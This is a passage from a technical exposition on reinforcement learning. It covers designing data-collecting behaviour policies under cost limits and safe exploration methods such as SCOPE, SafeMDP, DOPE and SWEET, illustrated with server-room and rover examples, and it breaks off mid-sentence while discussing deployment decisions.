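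The objective is the second moment (the average square) of the weighted return. The average weighted return equals the target policy's value under any behaviour policy, so minimising the second moment also minimises the variance. In each state, every term of the objective is a constant divided by a probability, and the cost limit is linear in the probabilities, so the problem is convex and has only one unknown per action.

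At the last step, the extended reward is the square of the reward. Before that, let Y be the weighted sum of later rewards. Its average after taking action a is $Q_t^\pi(s,a) - r(s,a)$, the target's expected reward from step t onwards minus the immediate reward. Expanding the average of $(r+Y)^2$ then gives

$$\tilde r_t(s,a) = 2\,r(s,a)\,Q_t^\pi(s,a) - r(s,a)^2 + \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\frac{\pi(a'|s')^2}{b^*(a'|s')}\,\tilde r_{t+1}(s',a'),$$

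where b* is the policy already designed for the next step. Chen and colleagues assume that each state and action has a fixed reward. If the rewards are noisy and the noise is independent of the next state, the engineer adds the reward's variance to the right side.

This recursion lets the engineer estimate the variance of whole episodes from individual logged steps. Each step gives a state, an action, a reward, a cost and a next state, which together provide one observation of the recursion's right side. Estimating the variance directly from whole episodes would be difficult, because the engineer would have to reweight every logged episode to match the new behaviour policy, and those weights become extreme over long horizons. With the recursion, the logs may come from several old policies, and the engineer does not need to know their action probabilities or estimate the transition probabilities.

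In a tabular problem, the engineer averages these observations for each state and action. In larger problems, fitted Q-evaluation replaces the averages with a regression. It estimates values for the last step first, then uses them to build the data for the step before it.

In the server room with noisy rewards, the extended reward at step 2 in a cool room is 1² + 1 = 2 for high fan and 3² + 1 = 10 for low fan. Both fan speeds cost 1, so the limit has no effect there and SCOPE picks low fan with probability 0.69. The recursion then gives extended rewards at step 1 of 11.2 for high fan and 26.6 for low fan. Without a limit, SCOPE would start with low fan 61 per cent of the time, as Liu and Zhang's design does. The limit caps this probability at 0.5 + 1.5κ.

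| Policy and estimator | Low fan at step 1 | Variance per episode | Expected cost per episode | Total cost for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, Monte Carlo | 0.50 | 7.25 | 3.00 | 2,175 |
| SCOPE, κ = 0 | 0.50 | 6.68 | 3.00 | 2,004 |
| SCOPE, κ = 0.05 | 0.575 | 5.93 | 3.15 | 1,871 |
| SCOPE, κ = 0.1 | 0.61 | 5.86 | 3.21 | 1,886 |
| Target, certainty equivalence | 0.50 | 6.25 | 3.00 | 1,875 |

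SCOPE improves on Monte Carlo even at κ = 0, because it can change the fan speed at step 2 without affecting the cost. However, running the target policy and analysing the data with certainty equivalence does about as well as SCOPE at its best, and it doesn't require designing a data-collecting policy.

### Why a solution always exists

The problem always has a solution because the behaviour policy can satisfy the limit at any step by copying the target policy's action probabilities. At the last step, its cost then equals the target's. At an earlier step, the immediate cost equals the target's, and the later cost is at most 1 + κ times the target's because the later steps already satisfy their own limits. The total is therefore within the limit as long as costs are never negative. The published proof leaves out this induction over later steps, but its conclusion holds.

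The same argument bounds the variance. In each state, SCOPE can use the target policy's action probabilities, so the second moment under its best choice is no higher than under the target. The variance from later steps is also no higher than under the target. By induction, the variance of the whole estimate is at most that of on-policy Monte Carlo, provided the rewards, costs and values used in the design are exact.

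The estimate is unbiased because the importance weights cancel the change in action probabilities. With exact inputs, SCOPE skips an action only if taking it and then following the target policy gives zero expected reward from that step onwards, so skipping it does not bias the estimate.

### A limit in every state

Chen and colleagues require the cost limit to hold in every state at every step. The expected cost of a whole episode, averaged over the starting states, therefore also stays within 1 + κ times the target's. An episode-level limit alone would be weaker, because it would let the collector take more risk in some states and make up for it in others.

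Suppose a company runs a test at two sites, and each episode is equally likely to take place at either. Both sites offer the two-action choice above, but the costs are swapped at the second. With κ = 0, an episode-level limit requires an average cost of at most 1.5. The collector can pick action 2 with probability 3/4 at both sites. The expected costs are then 1.75 and 1.25, which average 1.5, and the variance is zero.

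SCOPE cannot do this. At the first site it has to run the target policy, with a variance of 1 and a cost of 1.5. At the second it achieves zero variance at a cost of 1.25, so the overall variance is 0.5 and the average cost is 1.375. The stricter limit makes the estimate less accurate, but it prevents the company from using the safety of one site to justify extra harm at another.

The stricter limit also keeps the computation simple. Under an episode-level limit, the best action probabilities in a state would depend on the weight accumulated so far, because variance from later steps grows with the square of that weight while later costs don't depend on it. The engineer would then have to design a separate policy for every possible weight.

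### Results on grids and simulated robots

Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on grids with 1,000 and 27,000 states, where the state includes the time step. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and one move in ten went in a random direction. They generated the rewards and costs at random. For each grid, they designed behaviour policies from 1,000 logged episodes, which came from 30 policies of varying quality, and averaged the results over 30 target policies with 30 runs each.

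On the smaller grid, SCOPE had 55 per cent of the variance of on-policy Monte Carlo and 86 per cent of its cost per episode. On the larger grid, the figures were 58 and 85 per cent. Liu and Zhang's design, which ignores safety, had lower variance, at 46 per cent on the smaller grid and 48 per cent on the larger one, but its cost per episode was about 1.6 times that of the target policy. SCOPE matched the accuracy of on-policy Monte Carlo with 53 per cent less total cost on the smaller grid and 51 per cent less on the larger one.

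SCOPE's cost was well below the target policy's, and lower than the limit required. The two-site example suggests that this is because the limit holds the cost down in states where accuracy and safety conflict, while the cost falls in states where they agree, so the average is below the limit. Random rewards and costs should produce many states of both kinds. A real system in which the most informative actions are usually the most harmful would probably benefit less.

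The experiments also included five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a controller balances a pendulum or makes a robot walk. The cost is the size of the control action, since large actions cause sudden movements. The table gives variance and cost per episode relative to on-policy Monte Carlo. Multiplying these two ratios gives the relative total cost of reaching the same accuracy.

| Task | SCOPE: variance | SCOPE: cost | SCOPE: total | No safety limit: variance | No safety limit: cost | No safety limit: total |
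|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.61 |
| Walker | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.03 |

SCOPE saved 25 to 58 per cent of the total cost. Without a safety limit, the design caused slightly more total harm than running the target policy in three of the five tasks, even though it needed fewer episodes. Robust on-policy sampling, which keeps the data close to the target policy's proportions, had nearly the same variance and cost as on-policy Monte Carlo.

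The MuJoCo tasks are not tabular, because positions and speeds are continuous and no table can list every state. Chen and colleagues also had to divide the first component of the action into discrete choices. They left the other components to previously trained controllers, which they treated as part of the environment. The results therefore show what happens when the behaviour policy changes one part of the robot's control. Even on the grids, they fitted the values with a small neural network, which, unlike a table, can share information between similar states.

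### When the logs are thin

In practice the inputs are estimates, and errors in the rewards affect the result differently from errors in the costs. A wrong reward estimate usually makes the behaviour policy less efficient but leaves the final estimate unbiased, because the weights use the behaviour policy's actual action probabilities. In the server room, for example, if errors led the engineer to start with low fan 70 per cent of the time instead of 61, the variance would rise from 5.86 to 6.62, still below Monte Carlo's 7.25.

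*Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends Liu and Zhang's work and calculates how much of the variance reduction remains when the learned values have a given relative error. In its experiments, including one on matching resources to requests as they arrive, evaluation with behaviour policies learned from logged data needed substantially less online data than on-policy Monte Carlo.

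Missing data can still cause bias. Suppose the engineer in the server room has only baseline logs, which never contain low fan, and sets unseen rewards to zero. SCOPE then gives low fan an extended reward of zero and never picks it, so the new episodes lead to the same wrong value of 0.75 as the logs. A simple safeguard is to mix a small share of the target's action probabilities into the behaviour policy in every state. Because the target always satisfies the limit, the mixture does too, and no action that the target uses disappears from the data. If the share is small, some actions can still have very large weights.

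Errors in the costs are more serious because the safety guarantee then applies to estimated harm rather than actual harm. In the two-action example with κ = 0, safety depends on whether the logs rank the costs correctly. Suppose individual costs have a standard deviation of 2 and the logs contain ten uses of each action. If the average costs are roughly normally distributed, there is a 13 per cent chance that action 2 will have the lower average cost in the logs. SCOPE would then pick action 2 three times in four, and the expected cost would be 1.75 instead of the permitted 1.5. With 50 uses of each action, the chance of this error is below 1 per cent. The value estimate would still be perfectly accurate, so it would not reveal the error.

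Optimisation also tends to exploit such errors. Among informative actions, SCOPE favours those with low estimated costs, and some of these estimates are low only because of chance variation in the logs. Chen and colleagues raise the problem of small logs in their conclusion.

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, explain why the same problem affects the search for a good policy from logged data. Reward estimates can be useful as long as they rank the actions correctly, but enforcing a cost limit depends on the absolute size of the cost estimate. They found that a policy whose estimated cost was kept within the limit could severely violate it in the real environment. Their method instead limits an upper bound on the cost. It finds this bound by reweighting the logged data to make the policy's estimated cost as high as possible, while keeping the reweighted data close to the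 original and consistent with how states follow one another.

*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds how far a tabular policy planned from logs can miss its constraint. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2}{K\,d_{\min}}},$$

where K is the number of logged episodes and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest occupancy of any state–action pair in the logs. For ten steps, 1,000 episodes and a smallest occupancy of 1 per cent, this is about 3 out of a largest possible total of 10. Reducing it to 0.3 would take 100,000 episodes. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the formula shows that one rarely visited pair can weaken the guarantee.

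Using an upper bound with SCOPE takes some care because SCOPE's limit also depends on an estimate. Suppose we know from the logs only that action 1 costs between 0.8 and 1.2 and action 2 between 1.7 and 2.3. The plausible cost of a target policy that chooses each action half the time then ranges from 1.25 to 1.75. One might require the behaviour policy's highest plausible cost to be at most 1.1 times the target's lowest plausible cost, or 1.1 × 1.25 = 1.375. This rule would forbid running the target itself, because its highest plausible cost is above that limit.

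It is better to use the same costs on both sides and require

$$\sum_a \big[b(a)-(1+\kappa)\pi(a)\big]\,c(a) \ \le\ 0 \quad\text{for every plausible set of costs } c.$$

The target policy always satisfies this rule. With κ = 0.1, in the worst case action 1 costs 0.8 and action 2 costs 2.3, and the behaviour policy can pick action 2 with probability 0.60. Uncertainty in the logs raises the variance to 0.36, compared with 0.18 if the costs were known.

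### When the simulator is wrong

An engineer without enough logs might design the behaviour policy in a simulator. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose nested loops guard against errors in the simulator's transitions, solve

$$\min_{b}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \operatorname{Var}_{P,b}(Y),$$

where Y is an importance-sampling estimate and $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of transition probabilities that the engineer considers plausible. The result protects the engineer only if the real system lies within that set.

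They prove that after N updates of the behaviour policy, its worst-case variance exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, plus the average error in solving the inner problem. The proof assumes that no ratio π/b exceeds a constant C, and that the logarithms of the action odds are linear in a set of features. A tabular policy with one feature per state meets the second assumption.

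The guarantee has two weaknesses. The constant in the bound grows as $C^{2L}L^3$, so for C = 2 and ten steps it is about 1.5 billion, and reducing the bound to 0.1 could take more than $10^{20}$ updates. The theorem also assumes that the inner loop finds transitions close to the worst possible, but the proof for the inner loop shows only that its gradient goes to zero, which can also happen far from the worst case.

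The experiments are more encouraging. They covered three sets of randomly generated MDPs, the largest with 30 states and 15 actions, and an inventory problem in which a retailer orders stock under uncertain demand. When each method was tested on transitions chosen to maximise its own variance in one comparison, the robust method's variance increased least. The variance of Hanna and colleagues' behaviour policy search and robust on-policy sampling increased more than that of on-policy Monte Carlo, so a policy tuned to reduce variance in one model can be more sensitive to errors in that model than the target policy is.

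In another comparison, the researchers tested every method on the same altered transitions, and the robust method had a lower variance than on-policy Monte Carlo. But they had chosen those transitions to maximise the variance of Monte Carlo, which favours the other methods. They also used a neural network and its final policy, whereas the theorem covers the average of all the policies the algorithm finds. The results therefore support the general approach more than they support the theorem.

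This method protects variance but not safety. Suppose the server-room simulator gives a 0.5 probability of warming after low fan, when the true probability is 0.8. With κ = 0.05, SCOPE starts with low fan 57.5 per cent of the time, at a predicted cost of 3.15. The true cost is 3.84, which is 22 per cent higher. The target policy's true cost is also higher than predicted, at 3.6, so the behaviour policy exceeds it by 6.7 per cent instead of the permitted 5. A relative limit can therefore be nearly met even when the absolute cost is far above the prediction.

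Guarding against high variance can also increase the harm. If the engineer uses the tree recursion for certainty equivalence in the server room and plans for a warming probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the probability of starting with low fan rises from 0.69 to 0.73. Rewards in the warm state are noisy, so planning for more visits to it makes low fan more informative, but low fan is the action that leads to harm.

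Sun, He and colleagues (2024) address the cost side in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. They learn a policy that earns a high reward and satisfies its constraints under the worst plausible transitions, with guarantees on both at every update during training. However, they aim to find a good policy to deploy rather than to evaluate a given one. Applying their idea to evaluation would mean minimising the worst-case variance subject to a limit on the worst-case cost.

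A cruder safeguard needs neither logs nor a simulator. The engineer can require that, in every state,

$$b(a|s) \ \le\ (1+\kappa)^{1/L}\,\pi(a|s).$$

No sequence of L actions can then be more than 1 + κ times as likely as under the target, so the target-relative limit holds for any transitions and any nonnegative costs. In the two-action example with κ = 0.1, the behaviour policy can pick action 2 with probability 0.55, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.65. In the server room it can pick low fan with probability 0.524, which reduces the variance only from 7.25 to 6.79. In a ten-step episode, no action can be made even 1 per cent more likely than under the target. For long episodes, the engineer therefore needs some reliable information about costs to gain much from designing the behaviour policy.

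## Collecting data when some actions must never be taken

A limit on expected cost lets harmless steps make up for a harmful one. Suppose an episode has ten steps and the limit is an average cost of 1 per step. An episode with nine steps that cost nothing and one that costs 10 meets the limit exactly, even if the 10 stands for a destroyed server. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the excesses:

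$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(c(s_t^k)-\tau\big)_+ ,$$

where c(s) is the average cost of being in state s, τ is the threshold for a single step, and $(x)_+$ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With τ = 1, the bad episode has an excess of 9, and the nine harmless steps don't reduce it. For irreversible harm the sum has to be zero, which amounts to a ban on every state above the threshold.

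### Why the first trial needs prior knowledge

Suppose two systems are identical except that an action nobody has ever tried is harmless in one and fatal in the other. Until the collector takes the action, both systems produce the same data, so any rule for choosing actions is equally likely to take it in both. A rule that never causes the fatal outcome must therefore never take the action, even in the system where it is harmless. Data about other actions can't help unless the collector has reason to believe those actions are informative about this one.

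Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise say that without prior knowledge it is impossible to guarantee that every visited state is safe. The methods below rely on different kinds of prior knowledge, and some of them give weaker guarantees than a ban on certain actions.

### Tracing danger backwards

In the simplest case, an engineer knows which states are unsafe and which states each action can lead to. Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the unsafe states. They call a state potentially unsafe if every action available in it might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. An action is safe if it can't lead to either kind of state.

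Consider a version of the server room in which the controls no longer force the fan to high and the room can overheat.

| State | High fan can lead to | Low fan can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | Cool | Cool, warm |
| Warm | Cool | Warm, hot |
| Hot | Warm, damaged | Damaged |

Only "damaged" is unsafe. "Hot" is potentially unsafe because both fan speeds in a hot room can lead to damage. "Warm" is not potentially unsafe because high fan is a safe action there. Low fan in a warm room does no immediate harm, but it is forbidden because it might lead to a hot room. Both speeds are safe in a cool room.

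The recursion starts at the end of the episode, so it permits entering the hot state at the last step. This exception is unsuitable for servers that have to survive beyond the episode.

This calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Logs aren't enough to rule out a transition, because it may just be too rare to have appeared in them. That knowledge has to come from another source, such as the physics of the room or a cut-off switch.

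### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return home. Suppose an operator recalls an exploring robot at a random time. The exploration policy is safe if some return policy would then bring the robot home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. The probability of return is an average over the models of the environment the engineer considers plausible, weighted by how likely each is.

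Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. The first lists safe states and actions and forbids the rest. This can fail because an action with a small risk may be acceptable once but not a hundred times, so safety depends on the whole policy. (Chen and colleagues describe the method as keeping the agent within a predefined set of safe states, which is close to this rejected definition.) The second requires that a way back exist in every plausible model. This can fail because the agent may not know which way back to take. A robot might know that one of two exits is open without knowing which, and be trapped if it picks the wrong one.

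The third is to plan with the average of the plausible models. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model it opens on half the attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually. In reality the robot has a 50 per cent chance of never getting through.

Finding out whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for all problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a lower bound on the probability of return. They plan with the average model but subtract a penalty from every action whose outcome is uncertain:

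$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \bar P(s'|s,a)-P(s'|s,a)\big)\big],$$

where P is the unknown transition probability and $\bar P$ is its average over the plausible models. For the door, the penalty is 1/2 per attempt. If v is the bound on the probability of return, then v = −1/2 + 1/2 + v/2, because each attempt incurs the penalty, succeeds half the time in the average model, and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. This gives v = 0. The true probability is 1/2, so the bound is safe but pessimistic.

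The planner first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest bound from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the most informative exploration policy whose bound meets the safety level. Linear programming can solve both problems.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes that it couldn't climb. The table shows how much each explorer learned, measured by how much it reduced the entropy of the height map.

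| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The explorer without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Planning with the average model and no penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Safety and information don't conflict when an accident would end the data collection. However, as Turchetta and colleagues note, the safety level applies to each planning step and not to the whole journey, so small risks can accumulate.

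Episodic testing already requires a way to return the system to its starting state, because every episode begins there. This is easy if a technician can always reset the system. Any states that break the system belong on the list of banned states.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeMDP, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, uses the assumption that similar states have similar safety values. A measurement in one state can then show that a neighbouring state is safe before anyone visits it. The method also assumes that the transitions are known and deterministic. It starts from a small set of states known to be safe and adds a state only if it meets three conditions:

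1. The measurements so far show that its safety value is above the threshold.
2. The collector can reach it in one move from the current set.
3. The collector can get back to the current set by passing only through states that meet the first condition.

The following grid has six cells, and each number is a true safety value that the collector doesn't know. Values below 0 are unsafe.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
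|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: 3 | B: 3 | C: 1 |
| Bottom | D: 2 | E: 1 | F: −1 |

The collector starts at A and can move between neighbouring cells, except that it can't climb back up to A after stepping down to D. It is given a bound of 2 on how much the safety value can change per move, and its measurements are accurate to within 0.5. For simplicity, suppose each measurement happens to equal the true value.

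In round 1, the collector measures 3 at A, so the true value there is at least 2.5. Any cell one move away must have a value of at least 0.5, so B and D are safe. The collector can return from B, but from D it can only move to E, which might be unsafe, so it adds only B.

In round 2, the collector measures 3 at B. The same calculation shows that C and E are safe. The collector can return to B from either, so it adds both. It can also add D now, because the route from D through E to B is safe.

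In round 3, it measures 1 at C, 1 at E and 2 at D. To show that F is safe, it would need a lower bound of at least 2 at C or E, but both bounds are 0.5. It stops with five of the six cells and never enters F.

The result would be the same if F's true value were 1, since none of the other measurements would change. The collector therefore misses some safe states because it must never enter an unsafe one.

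The guarantee depends entirely on the smoothness assumption. If the engineer had wrongly assumed that values change by at most 1 per move, the measurement at B would imply a value of at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 at F, two moves away, and the collector would enter an unsafe cell. The engineer couldn't detect the mistake from the measurements beforehand, because the value could be as low as 2.5 at B and as high as 1.5 at C and E, which is consistent with a change of 1 per move.

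The full algorithm predicts safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a quantity at unvisited points and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It measures only safe states that might help certify new ones, starting with the most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the collector never enters an unsafe state and finds every state it could safely reach, up to the accuracy of the measurements. The bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the size of the safe region divided by the square of the required accuracy.

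In a simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover across an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version that did not check that the rover could get back soon got stuck, and a version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of a crater. A version that measured whichever safe transition was most uncertain stayed safe but explored much less.

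The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than it requires. Their lower bound was about 1.4 standard deviations below the prediction, and a normally distributed value falls below such a bound about 8 per cent of the time. They also had to tune the model to the terrain, which is harder on an unmapped planet.

### What a known safe policy allows

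Many papers on constrained MDPs guarantee zero violations during exploration, given only a baseline policy known to be safe. In these papers, a violation means that a policy's expected cost exceeds a limit, so the guarantees don't contradict the argument about first trials.

The collector can meet such a ceiling and still occasionally run a harmful policy, as in the earlier plan that chose a bad policy with probability 1/10. For example, if the ceiling is 2 per episode, the baseline costs 1, and an untried alternative might cost up to 10, then the collector can use the alternative in up to one episode in nine. Under a ban, it can never use the alternative, and knowing a safe policy only lets it keep running that policy.

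The slack, $u = d - V_{\text{cost}}^{\pi_0}$, is the difference between the ceiling and the baseline's expected cost. It is 1 in this example. Without slack, the collector cannot try anything uncertain.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show how to use the slack when rewards, costs and transitions are all unknown. Before each episode, their OptPess-LP algorithm raises every estimated cost to allow for uncertainty in the costs and transitions. It considers only policies whose raised expected cost is within the ceiling. At first even the baseline may fail this check, so the algorithm runs the baseline until the baseline's raised cost is less than halfway from its true cost to the ceiling. From then on, some policies that differ slightly from the baseline also pass, and the algorithm picks the passing policy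 with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

The allowances are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so when the slack is small, halving it makes the initial baseline phase about four times as long.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found in *DOPE* that OptPess-LP was so cautious in practice that it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. DOPE raises costs in a similar way, but plans with the most favourable of the plausible transition probabilities. This encourages exploration, and the costs are raised enough to cover the error if those probabilities are wrong.

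The table compares these algorithms with OptCMDP, which Efroni and colleagues published in 2020 and which allows violations during learning. Lost reward is how much less total reward an algorithm earns over K episodes than the best safe policy would. The rates leave out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The first row comes from Liu and colleagues' summary.

| Algorithm | What it knows in advance | Lost reward | Total violation |
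|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | No safe policy | $L^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | $L^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | $(L^3/u)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Bounded for all K |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | $(L^3/u)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | Zero |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | $(L^3/u)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ | Zero |

The zeros hold only with high probability. The bounded total for OptPess-PrimalDual, a second algorithm from Liu and colleagues, is also weaker than it looks, because it sums the differences between each episode's expected cost and the ceiling. Cautious episodes late in the test therefore cancel harmful ones at the start.

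The baseline phase can be very long. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, it lasts about $S^2AL^4/u^2$ episodes for DOPE and $S^3AL^4/\min(u, u^2)$ for OptPess-LP. In one experiment, Bura and colleagues simulate a device that streams media from a wireless station and can choose fast or slow service at each step. With 21 states, two actions, ten steps and a slack of 4, the formulas give about 550,000 baseline episodes for DOPE and 46 million for OptPess-LP. If the slack were 0.4, the formula would give about 55 million for DOPE.

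In the simulations, DOPE lost less reward than OptPess-LP. Neither exceeded the ceiling, but OptCMDP exceeded it substantially. Starting from a less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's losses slightly.

**A known cost model.** Sometimes the engineer knows what causes harm but not how the rest of the system works. AlwaysSafe (Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses this knowledge. According to Bura and colleagues, it requires a model in which the features relevant to safety can be separated from the others, so that it can work out a safe baseline by itself. It has no guaranteed limit on lost reward.

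In Bura and colleagues' other main experiment, an agent on a ring of three states can move on for free or stay put at a cost of 1. Each episode has six steps and a cost ceiling of 3. The cost depends only on how often the agent stays, so any policy that stays at most three times is safe, whatever the rewards are. Such a policy keeps within the ceiling in every episode, not just on average, because nothing about the cost is uncertain.

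### Learning which states are unsafe by visiting them

Xiong and colleagues ask how much harm is unavoidable if the collector knows of no safe action and must also learn which states are unsafe. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe until its measured costs indicate otherwise, and every transition as impossible until it happens. Before each episode, it works backwards from the states found to be unsafe, using the transitions observed so far, to identify and avoid actions that can lead to danger.

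If T = KL is the total number of steps, the total excess cost is at most of order

$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AL^2,$$

ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{ST}$ rate in general. With ten states, $\sqrt{ST}$ is about 316 after 10,000 steps and 3,162 after a million, so the average per step falls while the total keeps growing. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap, S divided by the gap replaces $\sqrt{ST}$, and the total stays bounded however long the test lasts.

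The second term can matter more than the first. There are up to S²AL combinations of step, state, action and next state. Each can occur unexpectedly once, which can spoil up to L steps. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, this term is 20,000. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the excess over 10,000 steps can't be more than 10,000, and the bound is uninformative for a test of that length.

With this approach, the collector finds out that a state is unsafe by entering it. That is acceptable for recoverable harm, such as a room that is briefly too warm, but not for fatal harm.

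### Exploring before the reward is known

In reward-free exploration, the collector learns the transitions well enough for any reward function before receiving the rewards. This is closer to evaluation than searching for a good policy is.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit on expected cost in every episode. Its method, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin. After each round, it calculates an upper bound on the error in each policy's estimated value that holds for any rewards. It then explores around the policy with the largest bound among those it can show to be safe. It stops when the largest remaining bound is small enough.

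SWEET also takes random actions with a small probability at a few steps to improve coverage. If it does this with probability 0.01 at each of two steps, the expected cost can rise by at most 0.02 (costs are scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1), so SWEET lowers the ceiling by 0.02 in advance. This keeps the expected cost within the original ceiling, but it can't enforce a ban, because a random action might be a forbidden one.

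Huang and colleagues report that the number of episodes matches or improves on the best results without a safety constraint, up to constant factors. Slack can be enough because an error bound for an allowed mixture of policies also limits the error for a target policy that is too costly to run on its own. In the original server room, suppose the cost ceiling is 2.5, the baseline costs 2 and the target costs 3. Choosing between them with equal probability at the start of each episode gives an expected cost of 2.5, so the mixture is allowed. SWEET's error bound is concave, so the bound for the mixture is at least the average of the bounds for the two policies. If the mixture's bound is 0.01, the target's is therefore at most 0.02. (This ignores the small safety margins.) With less slack, the target's share of the mixture is smaller and its bound is looser, and under a ban that share is zero.

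Learning enough for every possible reward can be wasteful when there is only one target. Xiong and colleagues give a reward-free version of their own method, which needs about

$$\Big(\frac{S^2AL^2}{\varepsilon}+\frac{L^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S\Big)$$

episodes and allows a total excess cost of order $\sqrt{ST}$ along the way. With ten states, two actions, ten steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.9 million. The earlier bound for evaluating one policy from evenly spread data gives about 2,000. Both figures leave out constants, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

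### Adapting these methods to evaluation

Safety guarantees carry over to policy evaluation more easily than guarantees about learning do. OptPess-LP's proof shows that, with high probability, all policies that pass its check are safe, regardless of how the collector chooses among them. An engineer could therefore choose the policy that gives the lowest variance for the target's estimated value, instead of the one with the highest optimistic reward, and keep the guarantee on expected cost. The bound on lost reward would no longer apply, but that bound doesn't limit evaluation error anyway.

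SafeMDP's goal also has to change for policy evaluation, which doesn't require mapping the whole safe region. If the target policy only visits A, B and C in the grid, the collector can ignore D and E. But it has to keep returning to cells with noisy rewards after confirming they are safe, which SafeMDP doesn't do.

Evaluation is harder when the target policy takes a forbidden action. If the action is known to be disastrous, we already know the target is unacceptable. But the action might be forbidden only because nobody has shown that it is safe, like entering cell F when its true value is 1. The target could then be a good policy, but we could not fully evaluate it safely.

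Let q be the probability that the target takes a forbidden action during an episode, and let G be the expected reward it collects before the first one. If the return from that action onwards lies between 0 and 1, then

$$G \ \le\ V^\pi \ \le\ G+q.$$

The collector can estimate G and q safely. It runs the target policy until the policy picks a forbidden action, then switches to the baseline instead of taking that action, and counts only the rewards earned before the switch. The baseline must be safe from that state. If q = 0.05 and G = 0.60, the target's value lies between 0.60 and 0.65.

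As with any gap in coverage, more data will not narrow this interval. A system where the forbidden action returns 0 and one where it returns 1 produce the same safe data, but the target's value differs by 0.05 between them. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.025 in one of them. Reporting the midpoint, 0.625, limits the error to 0.025.

Suppose q is known and the rewards before the switch have a standard deviation of 0.4 per episode. Extending the interval by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives the following widths.

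| Episodes | Width due to sampling | Width due to the forbidden action | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.05 | 0.207 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.066 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.052 |

After about 1,000 episodes, the forbidden action contributes as much to the width as sampling does, and a much longer test would achieve little.

In longer episodes, the timing of the forbidden action matters because everything after it is unknown too. In a ten-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, a forbidden action with probability 0.05 adds 0.05 to the width if it comes at the last step, but 0.5 if it comes at the first. Tracing danger backwards tends to forbid actions earlier in the episode, so it can make evaluation much less precise.

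Outside information could narrow the interval. For example, there may be logs from before the ban that include the action, or we may know that rewards, like safety values, change little between neighbouring states. If this information shows that the return after the forbidden action must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval's width falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

If the collector also counts the rewards after the switch, the average return over the same episodes is an unbiased estimate of the value of a modified policy. This policy follows the target until the target would take a forbidden action and then follows the baseline, so it never takes a forbidden action.

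## Deciding whether to deploy, with one candidate or several

An accurate estimate doesn't settle whether to deploy the target policy, because any estimate can be too high by chance. A cautious engineer uses confidence bounds instead. Let $\underline V^{\pi}$ be a lower bound on the target's value and $\overline V_{\text{cost}}^{\pi}$ an upper bound on its expected cost, each correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer deploys the target only if

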